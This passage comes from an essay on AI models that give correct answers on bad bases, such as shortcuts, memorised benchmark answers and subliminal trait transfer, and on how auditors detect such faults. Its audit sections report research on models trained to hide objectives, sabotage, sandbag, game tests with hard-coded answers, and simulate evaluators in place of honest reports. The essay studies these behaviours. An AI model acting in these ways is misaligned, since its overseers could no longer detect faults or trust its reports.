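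## How do shortcuts and hidden artefacts produce correct answers?

A model can be right for a bad reason even when no user has given it an opinion to repeat. Suppose a railway company trains a program on 10,000 photographs to tell valid tickets from expired ones. The company wants the program to read the date. But every valid ticket in the photographs happens to be green and every expired one orange, so a program that responds only to colour also gets all 10,000 right.

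The training score depends only on the answers. Reading the date and checking the colour give the same answer for every photograph, so they get the same score. A few exceptions would separate the scores only slightly. If 100 of the valid tickets were orange, the colour rule would still be right 99 per cent of the time.

Colour is a *shortcut* here, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Both rules score equally well, so which one the program learns depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn. According to *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), shortcuts typically use simple computations, which tend to dominate the adjustments that training makes. In the paper's logic problems, superficial features such as the number of tokens correlated with whether a statement could be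 proved, so a model could do better than chance without following any proof.

Suppose a passenger presents a green ticket with today's date, and the program correctly accepts it. The date is in the photograph, just as the departure board was in front of Ben, but the program doesn't use the date to reach its answer.

Removing a shortcut can expose it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes a test when a hint or loophole is present but fails when it is removed. Converting the photographs to black and white would expose the ticket program this way, but not in every case, because a program that guesses when there is no colour will sometimes still be right.

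Skipping steps is not always a fault either. Someone multiplying 4,817 by 0 can ignore the 4,817. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a model trained on artificial arithmetic problems in which certain values of one number were directly correlated with the solution. The model skipped steps more often when one of those values appeared. If such a correlation holds because of the arithmetic itself, using it is good mathematics. The colour of a ticket, by contrast, is correlated with validity only until the company changes its paper.

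### From Clever Hans to chest X-rays

The best-known historical example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner made a tiny involuntary movement on seeing him reach the right number. Hans was usually right as long as he could see a questioner who knew the answer. He resembled Ben under the truth-giving demon because his success depended on what someone else knew.

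Tom McCoy and colleagues found a similar fault in language models in 2019. The models had to judge whether a second sentence followed from a first. In their training data, it usually did if the first sentence contained all of its words. The models did well on ordinary tests, but often wrongly accepted inferences such as "the guard helped the passenger, so the passenger helped the guard".

In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported that programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays did much worse on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The programs had learnt, in part, how different hospitals took and labelled their X-rays.

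In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined how this can happen. They combined 2,597 X-rays of people without COVID-19, collected by the US National Institutes of Health between 1992 and 2015, with 535 newer X-rays from many sources, including some of patients with the disease. They then trained a program to distinguish patients with COVID-19 from those without it, using an existing model's representations of the images. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent, averaged so that the two groups counted equally.

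The average combined perfect accuracy on the older collection with 75.2 per cent accuracy on the newer images, where the program wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40 per cent of the patients who did not have it. Nobody in the older collection had the disease, so the program could have got those cases right just by recognising where the images came from. To find out what the underlying model was using, Kauffmann and colleagues traced which parts of two images made it represent them as similar. For pairs of patients who both had COVID-19, the similarity came from written annotations on the X-rays.

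The underlying model had learnt its representations by *unsupervised* training, without being given the diagnoses, so its shortcut did not come from labels. It was a medical version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, and writing inside an image is often useful for that. The original CLIP had the same tendency. It treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner, whereas two models trained by other methods relied on the trucks themselves. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every photograph in a test of truck types, the accuracy of a program built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. The drop is small, so the program's answers were far from solely based on the logo. But many programs can be built on one such model, and all of them may inherit the fault.

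### Answers about pictures that were never there

Many current language models accept images as well as text, and some tests ask them questions about images, such as what an X-ray shows. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models released in 2025 the questions from six such tests, three of them medical, without the images. The models still achieved on average 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images. When the researchers asked leading models about images they had not supplied, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time.

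Guessing could account for part of the 70 to 80 per cent of accuracy that the models kept without the images. On a test with four options, a model that normally gets 60 per cent right would keep about 42 per cent of its accuracy by guessing at random. The result also does not show that the models ignored the images when they had them. As in the experiment that replaced chains of thought with dots, a model may have a second way to reach the answer that it uses when the first is unavailable.

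Tests also differ in how much information the text of their questions contains. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from 80.89 to 67.56 when the images were removed. Scores on questions from another medical journal, *JAMA*, stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the text alone was enough to answer many of them.

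Asadi and colleagues also produced a case in which the image could not have been the basis. They trained a small text-only language model on the public questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it outperformed every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the correct ones supplied with the test. When it correctly answered a question about an X-ray, its basis was some pattern in how the questions were written, although its explanation described what the X-ray showed.

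This is closer to Ben's situation than the ticket program is, because the model gives a true answer on a bad basis, along with a convincing account of a good one. Whether the answer seems well based to the model is still an open question. Asking a model to guess is also a poor way to find out what it can do without images. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they simply left the image out.

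### Remembered answers

A model may also give a correct answer because the answer was in its training text. This case needs separate treatment because the model has learned the answer itself rather than a feature that happens to go with it.

The clearest evidence comes from a programming test called SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 problems describes a fault in a publicly available program, and a model passes if its changes to the code satisfy tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or of the original engineers' repairs. Gemini recited parts of a problem's description and the exact line numbers of the repair when given little more than the problem's ID.

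To find such cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question each of the three models over up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had stored. GPT-5 could see the repairs and might have given them away, so another model checked for leaks, and people reviewed the strongest examples. The method shows that the models had the answers, but not that they used them to solve the problems. They could be like the detective, who had the evidence against the butler in his notebook but suspected him for another reason.

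In one example, GPT-5.2 did use a remembered detail. The tests for one problem required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem's description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought that the program's developers had added a parameter of that name at around version 4.1. This was one of 31 problems it solved that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI also reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, often because the tests rejected correct repairs. A model that remembers what the original engineers did has an advantage on such problems that programming skill cannot replace. OpenAI recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too.

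People know many things, such as the date of the Battle of Hastings, without remembering where they learnt them, so a remembered answer does not necessarily have a bad basis. If a model gives the right repair because its training text included that repair, described by engineers who had tested it, this resembles remembering what a reliable witness said. Anyone willing to say that models know things could count it as knowledge.

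A critic could reply that the model may not understand why the repair works. It might give the same repair even if the problem were changed so that the repair no longer applied, as models did with the surgeon riddle. But a pupil who has memorised that seven eights are 56 knows it even if she cannot multiply 17 by 8. Her memory is a good basis for the answer as long as she reliably recalls the right one when asked. The same condition seems reasonable for a model, and it would exclude a remembered repair that the model gives for any problem that looks roughly similar.

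The more serious problem is that the tester's belief about the model can have a bad basis even when the model's answers have an ordinary one. OpenAI compares the models to students who have seen the questions and answers before an exam. Such a student may know every answer, but his mark is poor evidence that he could answer different questions. If a company concludes from a model's score that the model can repair the company's own unpublished programs, the conclusion may be true, but the score supports it much less than it seems to.

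### Traits passed on through unrelated data

With a shortcut or a remembered answer, someone who searched the training data could in principle find what the model had learnt from. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which that search would find nothing. They called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

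1. Researchers instruct a model, the *teacher*, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train another copy of the original model, the *student*, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although it was trained only on lists of numbers. The lists contain a *hidden artefact*, a trace of how the data was produced that shapes a model's answers but isn't visible in them.

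Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models derived from the same original but not between unrelated ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the Cloud group's explanation. If teacher and student start with the same parameters, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it, under suitable conditions, in a direction aligned with the teacher.

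A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters from the original model to the teacher. For a given input, let *J* be the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about *J*Δ. The student starts out identical to the original model. A training step that reduces the squared difference between its output and the teacher's changes its parameters by a small positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *J*ᵀ is *J* with rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this step and Δ is the same multiple of |*J*Δ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whenever their outputs differ, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the two models started with different parameters, they would have different tables, and the guarantee would no longer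 hold. The guarantee also covers only the parameters, so whether the student picks up a preference for cats along with them has to be tested.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's internal state in a particular direction, and that training on the numbers shifted the student's internal state in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the effect, and adding the shift to an untrained copy produced the preference for the animal. Different models represent concepts by different directions, which would explain why the effect does not easily pass between them.

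Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues regard it as a by-product of LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it depended heavily on the student's standing instructions. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its replies before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent when given the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9 per cent when given none.

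Tang and colleagues, however, produced the effect while training all the parameters of a small model. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, training text, sizes and designs, so models don't have to share any of these, though the effect is much stronger when they do. They counted a student as successful if it was more likely to name the animal than every comparison student, each of which had learnt from an unbiased teacher. When student and teacher came from the same model, 97 per cent of students succeeded, and the probability typically rose by 35.3 percentage points over a matched comparison student. When the starting parameters and the order of the training text both differed, 19 per cent succeeded, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent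 between models with a common origin.

Part of the trace can be simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the teacher's replies. These lists still produced between 40 and 92 per cent of the original effect in one family of small models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another. Earlier studies of larger models had found that the arrangement of the numbers mattered more.

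A preference for cats is neither true nor false, so these experiments don't show how a hidden artefact could produce a correct answer. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show this in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which it did correctly 95.2 per cent of the time. They had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests, removed everything to do with letters or spelling, and trained a student on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. In an earlier version of the experiment, a student's accuracy rose to 44.1 per cent, while a comparison student, trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same requests, stayed at 26.6 per cent.

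When this student counts correctly, nothing in the text it learnt from explains why. Its computation may still be a good one, because the teacher learnt from correct counts and the student may have acquired part of the same method. There is some evidence that it acquired a limited version, since it was right only 11.1 per cent of the time when the correct count lay outside the range used in training.

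Lists of numbers can also pass on an arbitrary rule. Dubiński and colleagues trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained only on this teacher's lists of numbers answered in French for 23.5 per cent of requests with women's names and none with men's. So whether a trait passed on this way leads to good answers depends on the teacher, and someone reading the numbers could not tell which kind of teacher had written them.

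### Can a strange basis be a good one?

People may be too quick to call a basis for diagnosis bad when they would not use it themselves, as with the annotations on an X-ray or the wording of a test question. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a feature can carry real predictive information even if no human can make sense of it.

He starts with images altered to fool an image-recognition program. In a famous example, a change too small for people to notice made a program classify a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers first assumed that such programs had learnt meaningless accidents of their training images. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained programs only on altered images and found that they could classify ordinary ones well. Removing the features responsible made programs harder to fool but less accurate.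 Features that people could not see were therefore helping the programs recognise real objects.

Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well, but only the second seems a sensible prediction. Similarly, the ticket program's data fit the colour rule and the date rule equally well. Philosophers have often followed W. V. Quine in trusting the similarities that strike people as natural, reasoning that evolution shaped our sense of similarity to be useful. But features our ancestors did not use may be useful too. For example, some birds' plumage looks dull to people but has bright patterns that other birds can see because they see more colours.

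However, a feature can be predictive without being a real property of the thing observed. Buckner distinguishes *signal* and *noise* from *artefacts*, which result from how someone collects or processes information but can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light was coming from, although there was no flare in the scene. Flickering sunlight in one German forest used to give Buckner the visual disturbance of a migraine, which perfectly predicted that he was cycling there on a sunny day but was not a feature of the forest.

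Kauffmann and colleagues do not discuss Buckner, but they take a much less tolerant view. They treat a model's reliance on irrelevant features as a flaw even where its predictions are correct, and they try to remove the parts of the model responsible. In one of their examples, a program looked for manufacturing defects by comparing photographs of products with pictures of faultless ones. It did well, partly because it relied on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers changed the software that resized the photographs, the picture quality improved but the fine detail disappeared. The program then missed 26 per cent of defects, up from 4 per cent, and its earlier high accuracy had not revealed the problem.

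That example is a good argument against trusting a feature just because it has worked so far, but a weaker one against strange features in general, since this feature failed because it depended on a particular piece of software. Buckner agrees that we should not rely on features blindly, and suggests three ways to separate artefacts from real features: finding out how they arise, checking whether different methods also detect them, and testing what happens when someone changes them. The annotations on the X-rays clearly fail the third test, because erasing them would not change a patient's illness. Patterns in protein folding might pass it. Buckner speculates that programs predict the shapes of proteins so well because they detect complex patterns that people cannot grasp. If scientists could produce a chosen shape by altering such a pattern, that would be strong evidence that the pattern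 was not an artefact.

Checking a result with other methods can miss a shortcut that they all share. The check works for the garbage trucks because only CLIP relied on the logo. But when Kauffmann and colleagues examined photographs of fish, all the unsupervised models they tested concentrated on the people in the pictures. Agreement between methods means little if they share the same weakness or have learnt from similarly skewed collections, in which fish usually appear in someone's hands.

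The dispute about a particular feature is therefore largely about why it goes with the right answer, and whether that reason will still hold where people intend to use the model. Even if it will, that might show only that the basis is reliable, and the case of the truth-giving demon showed that a reliable basis need not be proper. Whether a feature is a good basis also depends on what the answer is for. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes programs that detect a collapsed lung partly from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, and that do worse on X-rays without one. A drain is excellent evidence of a collapsed lung, and a human visitor to the ward could reasonably rely on it. It may be a good basis for a hospital that is sorting old X-rays by condition, but it is useless to a doctor who wants to find patients whose collapsed lungs nobody has noticed, because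 those patients do not have a drain.

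## How far can a hidden bad basis be detected in a model?

Schaffer's demon is undetectable by stipulation, so however carefully Ben reflects, it will still seem to him that he used his eyes. But whether a model's fault can be detected depends on who is looking and what means they have. When the railway's program correctly accepts a passenger's green ticket, the passenger can't tell that the program ignored the date. An inspector could find out in a minute by showing it a valid ticket printed on orange paper.

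Someone who reads a single answer is the least able to detect a bad basis. A tester can repeat the question and vary it, and a developer can also examine the model's parameters and training data. Schaffer's demon only has to fool its victim, so his argument doesn't require a bad basis that nobody could detect.

Grace can learn very little about the chatbot from its one answer about her ticket. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is using the sycophantic model or the discriminating one. Among users who are 70 per cent sure, the sycophantic model answers yes to 90.5 per cent and the discriminating model to 69.5 per cent. A yes should make her about 57 per cent confident that her chatbot is sycophantic. If she then learns that her ticket is valid, her confidence should return to 50 per cent, because both models answer yes to 95 per cent of users who are right.

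### Changing what should not matter

A tester can do much better by changing the user's opinion while leaving the ticket alone:

1. She collects questions about 100 tickets.
2. She writes two versions of each question, identical except that the user thinks the ticket is valid in one and invalid in the other.
3. She asks each version several times, because the software picks tokens partly at random and an answer can change for that reason alone.
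4. She compares how often the model says "valid" in the two versions.

If the model answers "valid" 90 per cent of the time in the first version and 50 per cent in the second, the user's opinion explains the difference. The tester can find this out without knowing which tickets are valid. She may also discover that a correct answer had a bad basis, since a model that gave the right answer when the user favoured it may give the wrong one when the user states the opposite opinion about the same ticket. Smith and colleagues think testers can readily measure sycophancy from behaviour. The same procedure can detect the influence of a hint, the order of the options or the format of a question.

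A changed answer does not always reveal a fault. If a user says that the guard has just accepted her ticket, a good model should take that into account. An unchanged answer does not rule out a fault either, because the model may also be able to reach it in another way. The tester can also vary only the features she has thought of.

She can also test the model on data where a suspected shortcut no longer predicts the right answer, such as tickets from a month when the company used different paper. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on the colour, though blur in the new photographs could also cause it. To rule that out, she could change only the colour in the original photographs. If accuracy does not drop on the new data, that data may contain another shortcut that she has not noticed.

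Rare faults are hard to find by asking randomly chosen questions. Suppose a model goes wrong on one ordinary question in 1,000, and the tester would recognise the error if she saw it. If she asks *n* questions, the chance that she never sees an error is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent for 1,000 questions. She needs to ask about 3,000 to reduce it to 5 per cent. If the fault appears only in circumstances that her questions never include, she will not find it however many she asks.

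### Looking inside the model

A developer can record a model's internal state while it answers, and can change that state. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe several tools for this. One of them, a *steering vector*, works as follows:

1. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the response is honest.
2. They record the model's internal state at the same layer for both prompts, and subtract one from the other to get a direction.
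3. They add this direction to the internal state while the model answers a new question, and compare the result with its normal answer.

A developer could investigate Grace's chatbot by comparing its internal states with and without a user's opinion, then removing the difference while it answers Grace's question. If the answer changed from yes to no, the yes probably depended on the opinion. But the difference might also include something else, such as a general tendency to be polite, so the developer would need to check what else removing it had changed.

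Other tools only read the internal state. Some break it down into features, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they traced a model's steps from Dallas to Austin. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state in ordinary words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that an oracle used to look for hidden information must not itself develop blind spots for it. Steering can also mislead, since the models that Sheshadri and colleagues steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have.

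### Blind audits

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues held a *blind audit*, in which one group trains a model with a hidden fault and others try to find the fault without being told what it is. Their model's objective was to exploit errors in preference models, the programs that score answers during training, and it had learnt to conceal this. Such a model might give a hiker sound advice to carry more water, but only because preference models score that advice highly. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams detected the objective.

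People cannot repeat the audit once they know the solution, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. It could chat with the model, search the model's training data and examine its internal state with special tools. It found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings. The training data and the internal tools were key to its success, which suggests that a developer has an advantage over an outside tester. But the researchers had used this audit to develop the investigator, so it may do worse on other audits.

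Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a wider range of faults. They trained 56 versions of a model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users even when they are wrong. Some versions learnt their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

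With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, another model wrote many passages of plain text for the version under investigation to continue. The tool did not use that version's internal state, and the tools that did were less successful overall. Results also depended heavily on how the models were trained. For models trained on conversations and given the more effective training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

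When the behaviour was deference to users, the investigator succeeded in 17 of 64 attempts using ordinary chat alone. It succeeded in 41 when it could also read longer conversations that another auditing program had held with the model. That is encouraging for anyone trying to detect Grace's problem, though the same conversations made the investigator slightly less successful across all the behaviours together.

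Thinking of the right hypothesis was much harder than checking it, so the investigator sometimes had the right evidence but did not know how to use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. Its internal features pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code.

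Later work suggests that some of the tools were poor implementations of a sound idea. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a new method of steering models towards honesty had a success rate of 83 to 91 per cent, compared with 35 to 39 per cent for the original honesty tool. These figures cover only the models trained on documents, which are easier to audit.

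Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models report their own faults. They trained hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that made each model describe its own. When they attached the add-on to new models, those in AuditBench, the investigator succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53 per cent for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for their best tool, which is almost as high as the add-on's result.

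The add-on did less well on a copy of the model from the 2025 audit. That copy had 52 behaviours connected with its objective. With the add-on, its answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of them, compared with two without it. None of the answers disclosed the objective itself, which was to get high scores from preference models. An auditor could therefore have corrected all 16 behaviours without finding the reason for them.

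### False alarms and missing faults

All 56 AuditBench models have a hidden behaviour, so tests on them do not show how often an investigator would accuse a sound model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two harmless models alongside three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An auditing program produced about 2,100 conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. He identified all three saboteurs with more than 97 per cent confidence and put the chance that either harmless model was a saboteur at less than 50 per cent.

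The program's own summaries and scores revealed only one of the three. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. This task was easier than the 2025 audit because the saboteurs had not learnt to hide what they were doing.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a much less successful audit. The auditors had to decide which of five models were *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below their ability. They classified one of the five correctly, and two when they could also train the models. Several methods raised false alarms because of harmless quirks in the models. Yet training on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. Developers may therefore be able to repair a fault that they can't reliably detect, at least if they have a correct answer to train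 on.

Researchers may try to plant a fault in a model and fail, leaving nothing to detect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before trying a new auditing method on them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, and the method worked on all of them, but they also had the most pronounced faults.

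### Does the model know better?

Auditors can sometimes check their conclusions exactly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) uses 20 copies of a model, each trained to hint at a secret word without naming it, so an auditor's guess can be checked against the actual word. In November 2025 Smith and colleagues argued that researchers have no comparable way to check a *deception detector*, a tool meant to reveal when a model is trying to make someone believe something false for some purpose. Testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

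Labelling is difficult partly because misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learnt that whining opens the door. The second explanation is more likely if it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. A model may likewise mislead people through a learnt response, without considering what anyone will believe.

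A model may also be treating the prompt as fiction. In one test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that it was, but in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and calm expression. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often named an AI safety researcher.

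A prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it more likely that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity than that Gemini was lying. In the other test, by contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its roles when they told it to stop roleplaying.

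Researchers could use a model's chain of thought to decide which of its answers are deceptive, but they would then label any deception that the model does not write down as honest. They could also train a model to have a particular false belief, but they would still need to establish what the model believes in order to check that the training had worked.

There may not always be a precise fact to discover. A man who has left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Such questions are harder to answer about models because their goals are also unclear, which makes it difficult to infer their beliefs from their behavior.

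These difficulties affect some questions about a model's basis more than others. A tester does not need to know what the model believes to find out whether Grace's opinion changed an answer. But she cannot use the same method to find out whether the model believed the ticket was invalid when it said yes.

### What training cannot guarantee

Developers would need detectors less if they could train a model to report what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether training can guarantee this. They call an answer *honest* if the model considers it the most probable one. In one example, an engineer trains a model to say whether computer code is correct by rewarding answers that match her own judgement. She may judge all the training code correctly and still be unable to spot subtle bugs in harder code.

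An honest model and an *evaluation simulator*, which outputs whatever the engineer would conclude, both get full marks in training. The simulator's answers in training are all true, but they are based on the engineer's opinion, so they resemble debased beliefs. A second engineer who judged the code the same way would not notice anything wrong.

In Friedl and colleagues' first result, an engineer makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict. A model that gets the best possible score from her will repeat those mistakes even when it has a better answer, so it must be an evaluation simulator.

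Their second result, the impossibility theorem, applies when she makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Let *Y* be the truth about a piece of code, *E* the engineer's judgement and *D* the model's answer. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In training, *E* always equals *Y*, so the answers that achieve *D* = *Y* also achieve *D* = *E*.
2. A model that aims at *D* = *E* everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training.
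3. The training method is *indifferent* between models that perform perfectly, meaning that it may produce any of them as far as the developers know.
4. So it may produce the model that aims at *D* = *E*.
5. On some harder code, *E* differs from *Y*, and that model gives the engineer's mistaken answer although its own best guess is different.

The theorem applies to models that perform optimally in all the training conditions. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the model is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that every question is about the value of one variable. For the first result, they further assume that the model's answers do not affect the rest of its environment.

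The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the training method is indifferent, meaning that it might produce any model that performs perfectly. If one of those models is a simulator, then the method might produce a simulator. Real training tends to favour some solutions over others, such as those that are easier to learn, and this could favour honesty or simulation depending on the case. So the theorem rules out a *guarantee* of honesty for indifferent methods, but it does not show that honest models are impossible or even unlikely.

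The theorem also leaves open training that rewards a model for its internal processing as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest doing this with tools that examine internal states. The theorem doesn't rule out detecting a simulator after training, either. A tester could plant a bug in some code that is subtle enough for the engineer to miss. If the model called the code correct, it might be simulating the engineer, or it might have missed the bug too. To tell which, the tester could look inside the model for signs that it had recognised the bug.

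### Faults that escape everyone

Once we fix the software's random choices, a model's parameters determine its answer to every prompt, so someone with unlimited time could discover everything it would say. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens, too many to test in practice. Theoretical work in cryptography suggests that, under standard assumptions, someone could plant behaviour in a model that no efficient test would find.

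Someone could know every answer a model gives and still not know the basis for those answers. Smith and colleagues imagine a program that stores all of a model's answers in an enormous table and looks up the right one for each prompt. The program and the model would give identical answers, but only the model would work them out. An investigator would have to look inside to tell them apart, and there she could inspect each step of the calculation. She might not understand what she found, but unlike Ben, she would not have to rely on how things seemed to the one being investigated.

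## Can an unsuspecting user learn from an answer that is right for the wrong reason?

Grace cannot inspect her chatbot's calculations, and nothing has made her want to. She believes its correct answer about her ticket. Whether her belief is knowledge depends on what a source must be like for people to learn from it.

Two other users receive true answers and suspect nothing. Omar inspects tickets on a railway line where every valid ticket is green and every expired one is orange. The same was true in the photographs used to train the railway's program. He photographs a ticket, and the program correctly labels it valid, though it has responded only to the colour. Lena maintains a copy of a publicly available program. She describes a fault to a chatbot, which reproduces the original engineers' repair from its training text. She believes the repair will work, and it does.

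### Speaker or instrument?

When a neighbour tells someone that it is going to rain, philosophers call this *testimony*. People can learn the same thing from a barometer, but a barometer does not give testimony. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that language models are like barometers in this respect. According to the essay, a person who asserts something stakes some of her reputation on it, believes it for reasons, and can answer questions about it, whereas a model's text, as of 2025, has no such mind behind it.

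The essay mainly complains about people who publish a model's text as their own. Grace knows she is using a chatbot, so nobody has deceived her in that way. She can also ask it follow-up questions, and the company that sells it has a reputation to lose. But the company does not vouch for each reply, and a chatbot that agreed with Grace because of her opinion may defend its answer for the same reason. So it is at least doubtful that anyone has *told* her that her ticket is valid.

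DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that a model can sometimes be a credible expert but not a credible ordinary testifier. DuVall considers three views of when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists require her to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable. Anti-reductionists allow her to believe the speaker unless she has a reason for doubt. Dualists require her to have reasons and the speaker to be reliable. DuVall concludes that a model's word alone does not justify a belief on any of these views. Grace has no reason for doubt, so an anti-reductionist who agrees with DuVall must say that the permission to believe covers only what people say.

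In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that models reliably pass on information that people have already established, but have no reasons for it themselves. Hila holds that anyone who does not understand why a claim is true must at least evaluate whether its source is reliable. By that standard, none of the three users learns anything from the model unless they have checked its reliability. The standard seems too strict for people in general. *Discrimination and Testimonial Knowledge* (2012) asks how young children can learn from parents and teachers when they are so undiscriminating about what they hear. Children plainly do learn from them, so a good source can apparently make up for an uncritical hearer.

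If a model is an instrument, people may still learn from it as they learn from a fuel gauge. Ernest Sosa discusses knowledge from instruments alongside knowledge from testimony in a chapter of Lackey and Sosa's *The Epistemology of Testimony*. His comparison between a belief and an archer's shot suggests that a driver who reads "half full" is right because the gauge responds to the fuel and she knows how to read it, so the two share the credit. The gauge must be dependable for tanks of this kind in these conditions, but it need not believe anything. She learns nothing from a gauge stuck at "half", even when the tank is half full.

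It may not matter much whether Grace's belief counts as testimonial. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, describes Alan, whose colour experience and colour words are both inverted. The blue sky looks yellow to him, so he believes it is yellow, but his word for yellow is "blue". When he tells his friend Eddie on the phone that there are blue skies, he is asserting that the sky is yellow. Eddie takes him to mean that it is blue, and Graham thinks Eddie thereby learns that it is. If so, a hearer can learn something nobody has asserted, and the lack of an assertion does not by itself prevent Grace from learning.

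### Must the speaker know?

According to the *transmission* view, testimony passes knowledge from one person to another, so a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. This sounds like common sense, since people cannot give away what they do not have. If models know nothing, then on this view nobody can learn from them by testimony.

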